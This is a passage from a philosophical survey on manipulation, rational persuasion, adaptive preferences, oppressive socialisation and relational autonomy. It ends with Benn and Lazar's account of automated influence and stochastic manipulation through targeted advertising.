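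Parmer also disputes the cases. The police owe the hostage taker no apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. The lack of an apology therefore doesn't show that manipulation needs no justification. It is disputed whether tactics like the basketball player's are permissible, and even if her taunts are, the conventions of competitive games may be the reason. Parmer rejects Gibert's objection to that appeal to convention. The saleswoman's case is harder to explain by convention. Her customer came for a sweater and may not realize there is a game, yet few customers would demand an apology on learning about the order of the displays.

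Finally, Parmer notes that people often complain that someone's behaviour was manipulative, and that the manipulation itself is what they object to. If Gibert is right, this complaint is never correct as stated, and she needs to explain why so many people make the same mistake. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but the need for one is a weaker objection than a counterexample, since people can correctly judge that Molly wronged Tom while misunderstanding why.

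### Cohen on the manipulations of an ordinary morning

Shlomo Cohen thinks philosophers have misjudged manipulation by concentrating on its worst examples. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) imagines the first hour of an ordinary person's day. She has set her alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry herself out of bed. Her daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas, so she tells the girl that dressing faster than her mother would prove she is "truly a grown up". Running late, she exaggerates the cause of the delay in a text to a colleague who is easily slighted. On the stairs she gives her grouchy landlord a big smile because she needs to stay on his good side.

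Cohen thinks that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and that much of it does good. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, so manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong. He adds that people could hardly cooperate without this "social lubricant", which calms insecurities and eases misunderstandings where reasoned argument would make things worse. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he even claims that manipulation is often essential to respect, because people rely on it to be polite and to protect one another's privacy. An embellished text message, for example, can keep a colleague from feeling insulted before a meeting.

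The main objection is that Cohen gets this result by using the word "manipulation" too broadly. Noggle grants that a neutral sense of the word suits some scientific purposes, but people who call an influence manipulative are usually criticising it, and a neutral definition misses that. Noggle has an interest in the dispute because he defends a rival theory, on which manipulation works by inducing mistakes and is bad because mistakes are bad, and he is Cohen's opponent in the debate that De Marco and Davies introduce in *Manipulation* (2026). Still, Cohen's own examples partly support the objection. Cohen includes choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators among the morning's manipulations, but later in the same chapter he says that dressing up for a job interview is not normally manipulative. A claim about what is typical of manipulation depends on which cases count as manipulation,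 and Cohen's theory deliberately does not define this sharply.

A reader who accepts Cohen's count must still explain why wrongful manipulation is wrong, and the explanation could be that it interferes with autonomy. One can believe that Iago wronged Othello by taking over his judgement without believing that the smile on the stairs wronged the landlord. Cohen's argument is more effective against the habit of assuming that anything labelled "manipulation" has harmed someone's autonomy.

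### When good reasons wrong the person who receives them

Besides these doubts about influence that is wrong under the model, there are doubts about influence that appears acceptable under it. If manipulation is the model of bad influence, rational persuasion is its opposite, and it is natural to assume that people who use only reasons and evidence do nothing wrong.

Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas deny this. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, quotes their definition of rational persuasion, which has four conditions: A brings it about that B adopts an attitude; A does so only by giving B reasons for it; B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons; and A intends all of this. The definition is deliberately narrow, so that nobody can dismiss a case that meets it as disguised trickery. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion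 online*, then argue that the features that make manipulation and paternalism pro tanto wrong also occur in cases that meet all four conditions. They do not need to identify a new kind of wrong, because a feature that counts against manipulation also counts against persuasion that has it.

Suppose a woman has heard the odds of an operation, declined it and asked her family to drop the subject. Her son thinks she can't be trusted to weigh the risks. Every morning for a month he sends her a sound medical study, until the evidence convinces her and she books the surgery. He changed her mind using only good reasons. Yet she could complain, much as the target of a paternalistic policy might, that he put his judgement about her life above hers. Noggle describes a similar character, who keeps offering arguments to someone who has every right to decide and has made it clear that they are unwelcome.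 He calls this an excess of influence but not manipulation. Garnett's parent of a missing child, who does not want anyone to argue her out of hope, has the same sort of complaint. Mitchell and Douglas think that online platforms are especially conducive to wrongful rational persuasion, and AI systems that persuade people by supplying facts also raise the question of when such persuasion is wrongful.

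Unlike the son, the persuader in Hugh Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023) is not open about what she is doing. Breakey imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she leaves the facts out to keep him from being misled. Everything she does tell him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

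Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis, and she believes that the thesis is true and justified. She knows of a true consideration that he might take as important evidence against it. She deliberately suppresses that consideration for fear that it will mislead him, and he has no compelling reason to expect this. The last condition exempts much ordinary advocacy, because jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and shoppers know that a salesman will not list his product's faults. Anna would also not be rationally manipulating Bob if she had left the facts out only to save time on what she considered a red herring, because she would not be controlling his evidence to win. Lack of time is a less convincing excuse, however, if they argue every week.

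Breakey identifies three things wrong with what Anna does:

- She disregards Bob's consent. He joined the discussion expecting an honest partner, and her strategy works only as long as he doesn't know about it.
- She disrespects his epistemic autonomy, his standing as someone who can weigh evidence for himself and from whom she might learn something.
- She disrespects his personal autonomy, his capacity to govern his own life.

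McKenna gives the related example of a historian who claims to set out the plain facts but selects only those that flatter his hero. McKenna says the historian may be engaged in rational persuasion but is clearly being manipulative. Conversely, a film of a factory farm with almost no narration may change a viewer's mind without stating an argument, and the change may be perfectly rational. McKenna concludes that whether someone changed their mind rationally does not settle whether the method used to change it was permissible.

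Anna's case and the son's cause different problems for the manipulation model. Anna's case supports the connection with autonomy that Buss and Gibert question, since Breakey explains the wrong almost entirely in terms of autonomy. But it conflicts with the usual definition, on which manipulation and rational persuasion exclude each other. A defender of the model can revise the definition and count Anna as a manipulator who uses true statements. The son's case is harder to fit into the model. He hid nothing, and he did not simply wear his mother down, because the evidence convinced her. An influence can therefore meet none of the tests for manipulation and still override someone's authority over her own decisions.

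If that is right, manipulation and deception are not the only cases in which one person's influence interferes with another's autonomy, even when coercion is set aside. The claim that they are the most serious cases is also much weaker, since Buss's courting couples and Cohen's landlord lose little or nothing, and Tonya may end up with more control over her life because Irving manipulated her. The claim that they are the clearest cases holds up best. Irving's lie about the job frustrates Tonya's own plan and puts his wishes in its place, and nothing in Buss, Gibert or Cohen makes that hard to recognise as interference. But Gibert's examples, together with the way Buss's victims go on choosing, suggest that damage to Tonya's reasoning cannot be what makes the case clear. Defenders of the model have to argue instead that it is clear because Irving frustrates her ends or subjects her to his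 will.

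## Influence that nobody directs: upbringing, adaptive preferences and ideology

Irving can frustrate Tonya's ends only because she already has some. Other people began teaching her what to want long before she met him, and nobody planned the result. If an upbringing gives someone ends that keep her in a bad position, she may pursue them contentedly all her life without anyone manipulating her. Benn and Lazar's recent structural objections to automated influence are related to this older worry, which feminist philosophers and theorists of ideology have developed in most detail.

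### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox finds he cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities. Breakey explains in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people typically come to want less, so that their desires fit what they can get.

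In *Sour Grapes*, Elster criticizes the utilitarian idea that a policy is good if it satisfies people's desires. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a strange justification for keeping them from him. Elster adds that if desires adapted to every situation, any policy would satisfy them, and a government that aimed only at satisfying desires would have no way to choose between policies.

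Elster also denied that the fox's new preference is autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives on autonomy, he attributed it to a "blind psychic process" that works without the fox's knowledge and spares him the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Unlike a person who discovers that grapes give her a headache, the fox has learned nothing, and unlike a Buddhist who trains himself to want less, he has not chosen to change. Nobody has manipulated him, because he gave up on the grapes only when the vine was too high. If Elster is right, someone can lose autonomy over a preference without anyone else interfering with it.

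Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to severe deprivation. She describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with a husband who beat her. Vasanti did not think the beatings were right, but she accepted them as "part of women's lot in life". Nussbaum traces attitudes like this to lifelong habituation, whereas the fox wanted the grapes first and then stopped. A woman who has always regarded beatings as part of marriage may never have had a wish for something better to give up. Elster's definition therefore fits her badly, yet her situation looks worse than the fox's, because he once knew that he was missing something.

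Outsiders can easily mistake a shrewd choice for an adaptive preference. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Serene Khader (2020) imagines Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and pushes her own interests only indirectly, because her colleagues would otherwise think her less competent or too aggressive. These habits take time and money, and may reinforce the expectations that make them necessary, but they also bring her better cases and promotions. Uma Narayan describes a community of women in India who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women appear pure. Closing the shrine to free them would make them poorer. Khader concludes that oppressed people who seem to be wrong about their own interests have often judged correctly what they would lose from a change.

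In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett compares a woman who grudgingly accepts a deferential role for financial security to someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Both have bad options, but neither has come to value what she is giving in to. The deeper form of the structural critique concerns people who would keep the subordinate role even if better options became available, because they think it is right or admirable.

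### Norms without a schemer

Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at university and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Cosmetics companies have tried to influence her, so manipulation may be part of the explanation. But she could have learned the same standard from the compliments of friends, who have nothing to sell. Ann Cudd calls desires like hers "deformed", meaning that people in an oppressed group come to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise have wanted. Many feminists share what Natalie Stoljar named the "feminist intuition", that preferences shaped by oppression cannot be autonomous.

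Steven Lukes made a related argument about politics in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Some political scientists had measured power by who won open disputes, and others had asked who kept disputes off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension, in which power prevents people from having grievances by shaping what they believe and want. A survey that finds everyone content therefore doesn't show that an arrangement is fair, because people may have learned to accept an unfair one. Lukes stressed that the ordinary behaviour of groups and institutions can keep a system biased even if nobody has chosen the bias.

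Sally Haslanger's account of ideology includes the shared meanings people use to make sense of one another, as well as their beliefs. In a 2007 essay she discusses a schoolgirl who tells her parents that crop tops are cute. Her classmates all treat crop tops as cute, so among them she is in a sense right, and her parents cannot correct her by pointing out a fact she has missed. If they object, they are objecting to the shared standard and what it does to girls. This makes it hard to model ideology on deception, because the girl may have no false belief to blame on a deceiver.

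Shared meanings can also lead someone to pursue a good aim in a way that harms them. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (Martin, 2024) discusses an American student who appeared in pornography in which men choked and humiliated her. She told interviewers that the work made her feel strong and independent, and that she was in control because she could always say no. The student wanted to run her own life and did not value submission, but in Martin's view her culture gave her a misleading picture of what a powerful, sexually liberated woman does. Martin calls this "thwarted autonomy". Martin also borrows a milder example from Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, in which a man finds it hard to take pride in being a stay-at-home father because everyone around him uses the phrase as a euphemism for being out of work.

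The kind of self-doubt that Gregory creates in *Gaslight* can arise even without a deceiver. Benson imagines an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, regards her outbursts as signs of hysteria and treats her as though she were mad. He need not be lying, since the medical establishment of his day agrees with him. Because she trusts him and respects medicine, she seems to have good reasons to stop trusting herself, and she ends up disoriented and without a sense of her own worth. Gregory's victim could recover by finding out what he was hiding, but this woman would have to find out that the doctors were wrong.

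### A wife whom nobody tricked

Suppose the girl whose whole town taught her that a good wife puts her husband's wishes first has grown up and married. She has become what the philosopher Thomas Hill called the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. When he finds a more attractive job in another city, she moves without treating her friendships as a reason to stay. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

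Suppose also, as Garnett does, that her husband has never threatened her and that she could leave him without becoming poor or disgraced. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, since most women in unequal relationships are making the best of bad options. But the assumption removes outside pressure, so if she lacks autonomy, the explanation must lie in her values, in how she acquired them or in the relationship they create.

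On Harry Frankfurt's theory, autonomy depends on whether a person wants to have the desires they act on. A smoker who wishes he were free of his craving does not identify with it, so he is not fully governing himself when it makes him light a cigarette. The Deferential Wife has no such conflict, because she wants to please her husband and wholeheartedly endorses that desire. She is autonomous on Frankfurt's test, whatever she was taught as a child, since he denies that the origin of a desire matters. Marilyn Friedman also judges autonomy by what people endorse on reflection. She thinks a woman whose subservience reflects her deepest commitments is autonomous enough to pass a threshold, but less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

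John Christman does take origins into account. In 1991 he held that a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks instead whether she would feel deeply alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. By this he means that she would experience the desire as a constraint and want to be rid of it. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to the cause only because people kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow her politics on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to them. Someone who thinks his parents were too strict is still autonomous if he is content with the character they gave him.

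The Deferential Wife would probably pass this test too. If she were shown that her deference came from her mother, her teachers and the sermons she heard as a child, she might answer that she is grateful to all of them. But Christman also requires that the reflection not take place under influences that guarantee its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave a person hardly any chance to raise questions. The wife is therefore autonomous if her teachers encouraged argument and she still came to value deference, but she may not be if they punished curiosity. Benson objects that the historical test fails when norms are deeply ingrained. The student who worries about her looks would hardly have resisted learning to worry about them, even if she had seen it happening.

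Relational theories such as Marina Oshana's reach a different verdict because they make certain social conditions part of autonomy itself. In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argues against theories that consider only a person's psychology. On her view, the Deferential Wife is not autonomous because her subordinate position denies her real power over her own life, not because she likes that position. By contrast, a prisoner who leaves jail and longs to go back is autonomous, provided he can reason competently, because nobody is running his life any more. If two submissive housewives have the same psychology but only one lives in a society that allows wives to leave, that one is more autonomous.

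Garnett's assumptions create a problem for Oshana. If the Deferential Wife could refuse her husband's wishes tomorrow with few bad consequences, it is unclear what control she lacks. Oshana can reply that her husband still decides how she lives, but he does so only because she treats his wishes as decisive, so an explanation of her position must include her attitudes after all.

Garnett offers an explanation of this kind. He says that a person defers to someone, in the sense that threatens autonomy, if she treats his wanting something as an especially weighty reason to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's threat creates the same sort of reason, since his victim has to do whatever he wants, whether that is handing over her money or standing on one leg. The Deferential Wife gives her husband's wishes the same weight without being threatened. Ordinary love is different because it responds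 to a person's interests. A loving daughter might refuse to let her father move in with her because she thinks he would be better off in a care home, while a deferential daughter would take him in because he wanted it.

On this account, the wife's choice to live as she does may be fully autonomous, but the life she has chosen contains less autonomy because someone else's will directs it. Garnett preserves the idea that heteronomy is rule by another person, and shows that such rule doesn't require manipulation or even any action by the person who rules. He also goes further than he did in *The Autonomous Life*, where one person's influence on another's preferences counted as subjection only if the person exerting it intended it. But his explanation does not cover everyone the structural critique concerns. Benson's student obeys a standard of beauty, and there may be no particular person whose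 changing wishes she would follow.

### If everyone is socialised

A woman who values independence may have learned to do so from a mother who praised it and a school that rewarded it, and she chose neither. Garnett points out that the Deferential Wife could have acquired her values through the same processes of education and upbringing by which people generally acquire fundamental values. If a desire is heteronomous because the person did not choose the influences that formed it, then the Deferential Wife's desire to defer is heteronomous, but so is a feminist critic's desire for independence.

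Reflecting on their desires does not free people from the influence of their upbringing, because upbringing also shapes the standards by which they judge those desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy, critics of Frankfurt's approach argue that this problem of origins leads to a regress. If a person's judgement of her desires needs a further endorsement to make it hers, that endorsement needs another, and so on without end.

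Influence from others also helps people become self-governing. Annette Baier calls people "second persons", meaning that they become persons through the others who raised them. Jennifer Nedelsky says that relationships with parents, teachers and friends, rather than isolation, enable people to be autonomous. If parents tried to protect a child's autonomy by never influencing her, she would have no language in which to ask herself what she wanted.

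Few philosophers would agree with a determinist who concluded that nobody is autonomous because society has produced all of a person's values, since the concept could then no longer protect ordinary adults from other people's interference. It is harder to answer someone who grants that most people are autonomous but asks for a principled way to tell harmful socialisation from the rest. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, finds it intuitive that oppressive socialisation undermines autonomy but hard to construct a plausible theory of when it does.

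On the manipulation model, an upbringing threatens a child's autonomy only if somebody uses it to steer her for his own ends. This test is clear, but it counts Vasanti's case as harmless if nobody set out to make her accept the beatings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Jones is on a crowded underground train where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, and he takes the opportunity to knock a rival for a job out of the door. Accidental bumps are unavoidable, but that does not excuse a deliberate one. Likewise, manipulators cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that everyone is socialised. Yet if the crowd had pushed the rival out by accident, he would still have missed his interview, even though nobody would have wronged him.

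Critics of socialisation therefore have to find something wrong with particular upbringings, for example in the values they teach, the questions they discourage or the opportunities they leave open. They cannot object only that a person did not choose her upbringing, since nobody does.

### What follows from calling a choice inauthentic

Suppose a social worker decides, after reading Oshana, that the Deferential Wife is not autonomous. The usual objection to paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good) is that it violates their autonomy. This objection is weaker if the wife has little autonomy, so the social worker may feel free to decide for her.

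Khader develops this worry most fully, objecting to any theory that makes good social conditions part of autonomy. Oppressed people lack those conditions by definition, so on such theories they are systematically less autonomous than the people who dominate them, and seem to have a weaker claim to make their own decisions. Dominant groups have often said this about the people beneath them, and these theories would give it a feminist justification. And if good options are part of autonomy, a government could increase a woman's autonomy by forcing options on her that she does not want.

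It could also overlook what she loses. Suppose Lydia has grown to enjoy straightening her hair and being agreeable. A reform that made these habits impossible might benefit women in the long run, but it would take away something she cares about. Khader objects that a theory that treats opportunities and self-direction as parts of one good makes it too easy to say that the new opportunities make up for her loss.

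Some people reason the way Khader fears. She quotes the editors of a book on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories infer that women's "illiberal" choices do not deserve respect. Narayan says that supporters of coercive policies against practices such as veiling often argue that women with so few options are not really choosing. Oshana herself accepts that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect a person's autonomy from her own conduct.

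Other relational theorists resist the inference. Stoljar says that women need the freedom to do otherwise than oppressive norms require, which is a demand for opportunities, not compulsion. Khader replies that compulsion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Mandatory vaccination, for example, gives people the best chance of avoiding rubella, and Clare Chambers has argued on similar grounds that banning breast implants would free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-determination, which includes having opportunities; self-governance, which includes decision-making skills; and self-authorisation, which is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. On this view, a reformer could improve a woman's opportunities without assuming that she cannot think for herself. Khader grants that this separates opportunities from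 self-governance, but asks why self-governance should take priority when they conflict. If the answer is that self-governance is the core of autonomy, she sees little reason to call opportunities "autonomy" at all.

James Rocha, who took part in a symposium on relational autonomy with Benson (*Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, 2011), suggests basing respect on a person's capability for autonomy. The Deferential Wife has that capability, whether or not her present values are her own, so she is entitled to the same respect as anyone else. This seems a sensible way to separate the diagnosis that her values are not her own from permission to disregard them. It does not completely solve the problem, because people who already doubt a woman's judgement may still use the diagnosis to justify ignoring her.

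Part of the difficulty is that there is no manipulator whom the police could restrain while leaving the victim alone. When a whole town has taught a woman to defer, it is much easier to interfere with her than with the town. Reformers can still target the social arrangement without overruling her, for instance by changing inheritance law or making divorce affordable.

Narayan avoids the problem by setting a low bar for autonomy. She would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious mental impairment or literal coercion. The Deferential Wife easily qualifies. Someone who agrees with Narayan can still condemn the norms of the wife's town as unjust, and Khader notes that one can say a lack of opportunities harms people without making any claim about their autonomy. This approach is a serious rival to the structural critique, much as Gibert's appeal to other rights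 is a rival to the usual account of manipulation. But it does not capture the thought that Vasanti's upbringing has affected both her situation and her ability to see what is wrong with it.

### Where to draw the line

If some kinds of socialisation undermine autonomy, we need a test to identify them. One proposed test is whether the person would endorse her desires on reflection. The Deferential Wife suggests that this test is too lenient, but Christman's discussion of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* shows that it can also be too strict. Jude has separated from his wife, Arabella, and loves his cousin Sue so much that the thought of losing her brings him out in a cold sweat. When he reflects on these feelings, his Christian upbringing and sense of duty to Arabella lead him to reinterpret them as a friend's concern for a relative. If his reflective judgement decides which desires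 are his own, the friendly concern counts as his and the love doesn't, which seems backwards. Christman could say that Jude's upbringing has distorted his reflection, but he would then need to know which upbringings distort reflection, and the test was supposed to reveal that.

Others ask whether the person can respond to reasons. Susan Wolf holds that an autonomous person must be able to recognise what is really right and wrong. Her example is JoJo, who grew up admiring his father, a sadistic dictator, and shares all his values. Wolf argues that this upbringing destroyed JoJo's ability to tell right from wrong, so he is neither free nor responsible for what he does. Stoljar makes a similar demand. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, reports her view that people who have absorbed oppressive norms lack "normative competence", which requires true beliefs and critical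 reflection.

This may be a good reason to blame JoJo less. It is a weaker reason to deny that he governs himself, since he chooses his cruelties, enjoys them and takes orders from nobody. Garnett says, more generally, that recognising true values and ruling oneself are both good, but that it takes an argument to show they are the same thing. A test that requires correct values also makes autonomy depend on living in an approved way. Christman objects to such theories, and a review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his objection with a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. On these theories, a soldier could affirm the code after long reflection on his life and still not count as autonomous.

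Benson once proposed a more modest version, which requires only that a person be able to apply the standards of the people and institutions around her. JoJo might meet this requirement, but so would the student who worries about her looks, because she understands the standards of beauty around her very well.

In Stoljar's more recent work, a woman is autonomous only if she has real alternatives, meaning that she can depart from oppressive norms without suffering for it. People who resist are a problem for this condition. Oshana describes a woman under Taliban rule who may not earn her own living, can travel only with a male relative, and faces harsh punishment for any show of independence. Suppose that her neighbour lives under the same rules but secretly teaches girls to read. Neither woman can depart from the rules without risking severe punishment, so both fail the test, yet the teacher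 seems to be a striking example of self-government. Diana Meyers describes such people as "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on opposing social norms. Oshana can answer that even if the teacher's decision to teach is locally autonomous, she lacks global autonomy because the authorities could end her work at any time. This fairly describes what the regime has taken from her, but the test still doesn't capture the most important difference between her and an obedient neighbour.

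Having real alternatives would not settle the Deferential Wife's case either, because by stipulation she has plenty of them and has never thought of using one.

A final question is whether people can contest the arrangement they live under. Andrea Westlund applies this idea to the individual, arguing that an autonomous person is disposed to answer for her commitments when other people challenge them, or when she imagines that they do. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as autonomous only the one who takes criticism seriously and replies to it, even if it never persuades her. The other cannot engage with criticism at all. Whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous therefore depends on whether she can speak for her way of life herself or can only repeat what her husband would say.

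Westlund intends the test to be neutral about how people should live. Benson doubts that it is, since a person who holds herself answerable is already applying a standard to herself, and must also think herself competent and worthy to reply. Rocha worries that the test counts too many people as autonomous. His example is Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch who does not know that he is black and has written many books defending his views. Rocha supposes that Bigsby would remain racist after learning his race, but lose all his self-respect. He could still answer every critic, so on Westlund's test he would be autonomous even though his values were now directed against himself. His answers would show how thoroughly he had learned the ideology, but would not establish that it was his own.

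The same idea applies to institutions. One can ask whether the people who live under a norm have a way to object to it, and whether their objections could change anything. This version fails in the situation Lukes described. A town might hold open meetings where any wife could complain, and hear no complaints for fifty years because every girl there has learned that good wives do not complain. The meetings alone would not show that the wives' silence was consent.

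The ability to contest nevertheless has an advantage over the other tests, because the remedy it implies does not require anyone to overrule the person whose autonomy is in doubt. Meyers gives examples from education programmes about female genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their own sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from different cultures. The organisers hoped to influence the women, but a woman could take part fully and still defend the practice afterwards.

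## Influence that is slight each time and large in total

Vasanti's upbringing affected her whole life, so its critics can point to someone who lost a great deal. Much online influence is harder to criticise in this way. An advertisement or a recommended video usually changes very little about the person who sees it, but a company may show it to millions of people and show them something similar the next day. Benn and Lazar offer a detailed account of what can be wrong with such influence.

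Benn and Lazar define Automated Influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and to target them with interventions intended to shape their behaviour. Online advertising is the crudest form, and newsfeeds, search results and recommendations are others. The influence may serve the user's ends, somebody else's or both. For example, a video site may help a viewer find something she enjoys so that it can show her more advertisements. They accept that people would be lost on the internet without some help of this sort.

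Interactional critique examines what one party does to another. It rests on claims that each person has in her own right, such as a slave's claim to be free, which holds whether or not anyone else agrees. Structural critique examines how wider arrangements distribute power, knowledge and resources, and looks at effects that are small for each person but large in total. Benn and Lazar think no individual has a claim to one particular distribution of power. People have to decide together which one they want, so a structural critic needs other people's support in a way that an abolitionist did not.

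They illustrate the difference with privacy. Suppose a user can let a company record everything she does on its site, share only the technical data she can't avoid sharing, or stay off the site. The company may need full records from only a fifth of its users to train a model that infers sensitive facts about the rest from the little they share. Once that fifth has agreed, refusing does little to protect the others. Each person's consent looks harmless, but together they leave everyone else without a reasonable way to refuse.

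The money at stake is also slight for each person and large in total. Some critics say that companies exploit users by taking their data cheaply, but one person's data is worth almost nothing. Benn and Lazar compare it to a jigsaw piece that has many copies, from a puzzle that is priceless when complete. Someone who buys the pieces and assembles the puzzle has not obviously cheated any one seller. Users as a group have a better complaint, because together they supplied something enormously valuable and have no say over its use.

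### Why a targeted advertisement is usually a small wrong

Benn and Lazar consider manipulation as a third objection, after privacy and exploitation. They hold that one person manipulates another if he undermines her decision-making power in order to change her behaviour, for instance by preying on her emotions, passing whims or biases. This condition is meant to be sufficient, and they leave open whether there are other kinds of manipulation. Decision-making power is roughly the ability to choose among one's options, given one's beliefs, in ways that advance one's goals. The manipulator need not hide what he is doing, since many biases work even on people who know about them.

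Benn and Lazar think manipulation is wrong for two reasons. It subordinates the victim's will, which undermines her autonomy, and the manipulator places himself above her, which is disrespectful. Both reasons would fit Raz's or Garnett's account. Benn and Lazar therefore accept much of the manipulation model, and they ask how much of the trouble with Automated Influence it explains.

Benn and Lazar regard most targeted advertising as familiar market research. An advertiser can tailor the message, showing an anxious man a frightening version of an advertisement and his sociable neighbour a cheerful one. This may be manipulative, but ordinary advertisers also exploit biases. More often, advertisers choose which product to show each person, so that someone who owns a smart scale sees advertisements for diet food. She might be less inclined to buy if she knew why she was seeing them, and Benn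 and Lazar count that concealment against the practice.

They hold that manipulation is more serious the more successful it is and the more it worsens the victim's choice. Targeted advertising scores low on the first measure, since the research they cite finds that it seldom changes what any one person does, especially when much is at stake. They think it usually scores low on the second measure too. An extra purchase costs the buyer little, and even someone who switches her vote loses little, because her vote almost certainly won't decide the election.

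The point about voting is less convincing than the point about shopping because it measures the voter's loss by the consequences for her, and people can care about how they voted regardless of the consequences. A nurse who let an advertisement frighten her into voting for a party she has opposed all her life may be appalled when she realises what happened, even though her vote changed nothing. If manipulation is wrong partly because it subordinates someone's will, her complaint doesn't depend on the result of the election.

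Benn and Lazar make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what advertisers and recommendation systems showed them. They say these people have suffered a morally serious kind of manipulation.

### Two million voters

Suppose a campaign shows advertisements to 2 million people who intend to vote for its opponent, and the advertisements give each of them a 0.5% chance of switching sides. On average, 10,000 will switch. Each switch costs the opponent one vote and gives the campaign's candidate one, so the margin moves by about 20,000 votes. That can decide a close election, even though each voter had a 99.5% chance of not switching.

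The total is also far more predictable than any individual's vote. If the voters decide independently, the number who switch will fall between about 9,800 and 10,200 in 95 cases out of 100. The campaign can therefore plan for the total without knowing which voters will switch.

Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a considerable effect on the group. They add that it exploits weaknesses in how groups decide, particularly people's failure to coordinate. Their example from commerce is the Amazon Prime badge. Each shopper may benefit from choosing products that carry it, but together those choices concentrate retail in one company and put its competitors out of business. Benn and Lazar are most troubled that a few skilled people gain so much power over a population.

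That concern can shrink while the concern about individuals grows. If the opposing candidate runs an equally effective campaign aimed at 2 million of the first candidate's supporters, another 10,000 people switch in the other direction, and the margin returns to where it started. Neither campaign has gained any power over the outcome, but twice as many people have changed their votes because someone manipulated them. The second campaign could be an improvement only from a structural point of view.

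Stochastic manipulation also differs from influence that changes everyone by an imperceptible amount. In an example of such influence from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each increase their victims' pain by too little for anyone to feel, yet together they cause agony. In the election, by contrast, most people don't change at all and 10,000 change their votes completely. A newsfeed may do both, for example by making all its users very slightly more afraid of crime and persuading a few of them to buy guns.

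People who contribute to a total like this often excuse themselves by saying their own part is tiny. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) answers that "small effects are still effects". The excuse is even weaker for a company that runs the whole newsfeed, since it has made all the small contributions itself.

### Does a small chance make a small wrong?

Benn and Lazar deny that stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the people whose behaviour it changes. To follow their argument, imagine a manipulator who uses a method that almost always works on Ann, and it does. He uses a method that seldom works on Ben and Cara. Ben gives in and Cara doesn't. The argument has four steps:

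1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that he wrongs Ben as seriously as he wrongs Ann.
2. A failed attempt to wrong someone is not much less serious than a successful one, so he wrongs Cara almost as seriously as Ben.
3. He therefore wrongs Cara almost as seriously as Ann.
4. But Cara clearly has a much weaker complaint than Ann, so the supposition about Ben must be false.

They conclude that a manipulator may wrong someone much less seriously when his chance of success was low, because they think the disrespect he shows depends on that chance. They grant that Ben loses as much autonomy as Ann.

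This last concession creates a problem for the second step. If manipulation is wrong partly because of what it does to the victim's autonomy, then Ben has suffered something that Cara escaped, and the gap between their complaints could be wide. That gap would explain why Cara's complaint is so much weaker than Ann's without discounting Ben's. Someone who deletes a fraudulent email has a grievance against the sender, but few people would consider it nearly as serious as that of someone who lost her savings.

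*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) had already defended the link between risk and disrespect in cases of physical harm. In its example, Allie demolishes a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she has checked the building and puts the chance that anyone is there at 1%. In another she hears a voice, which might be a television, and puts the chance at 80%. Lazar argues that she wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second version, although he dies in both. Her decision shows how little she values a life. If she goes ahead at 80%, she values avoiding an innocent person's death at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 1%, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit.

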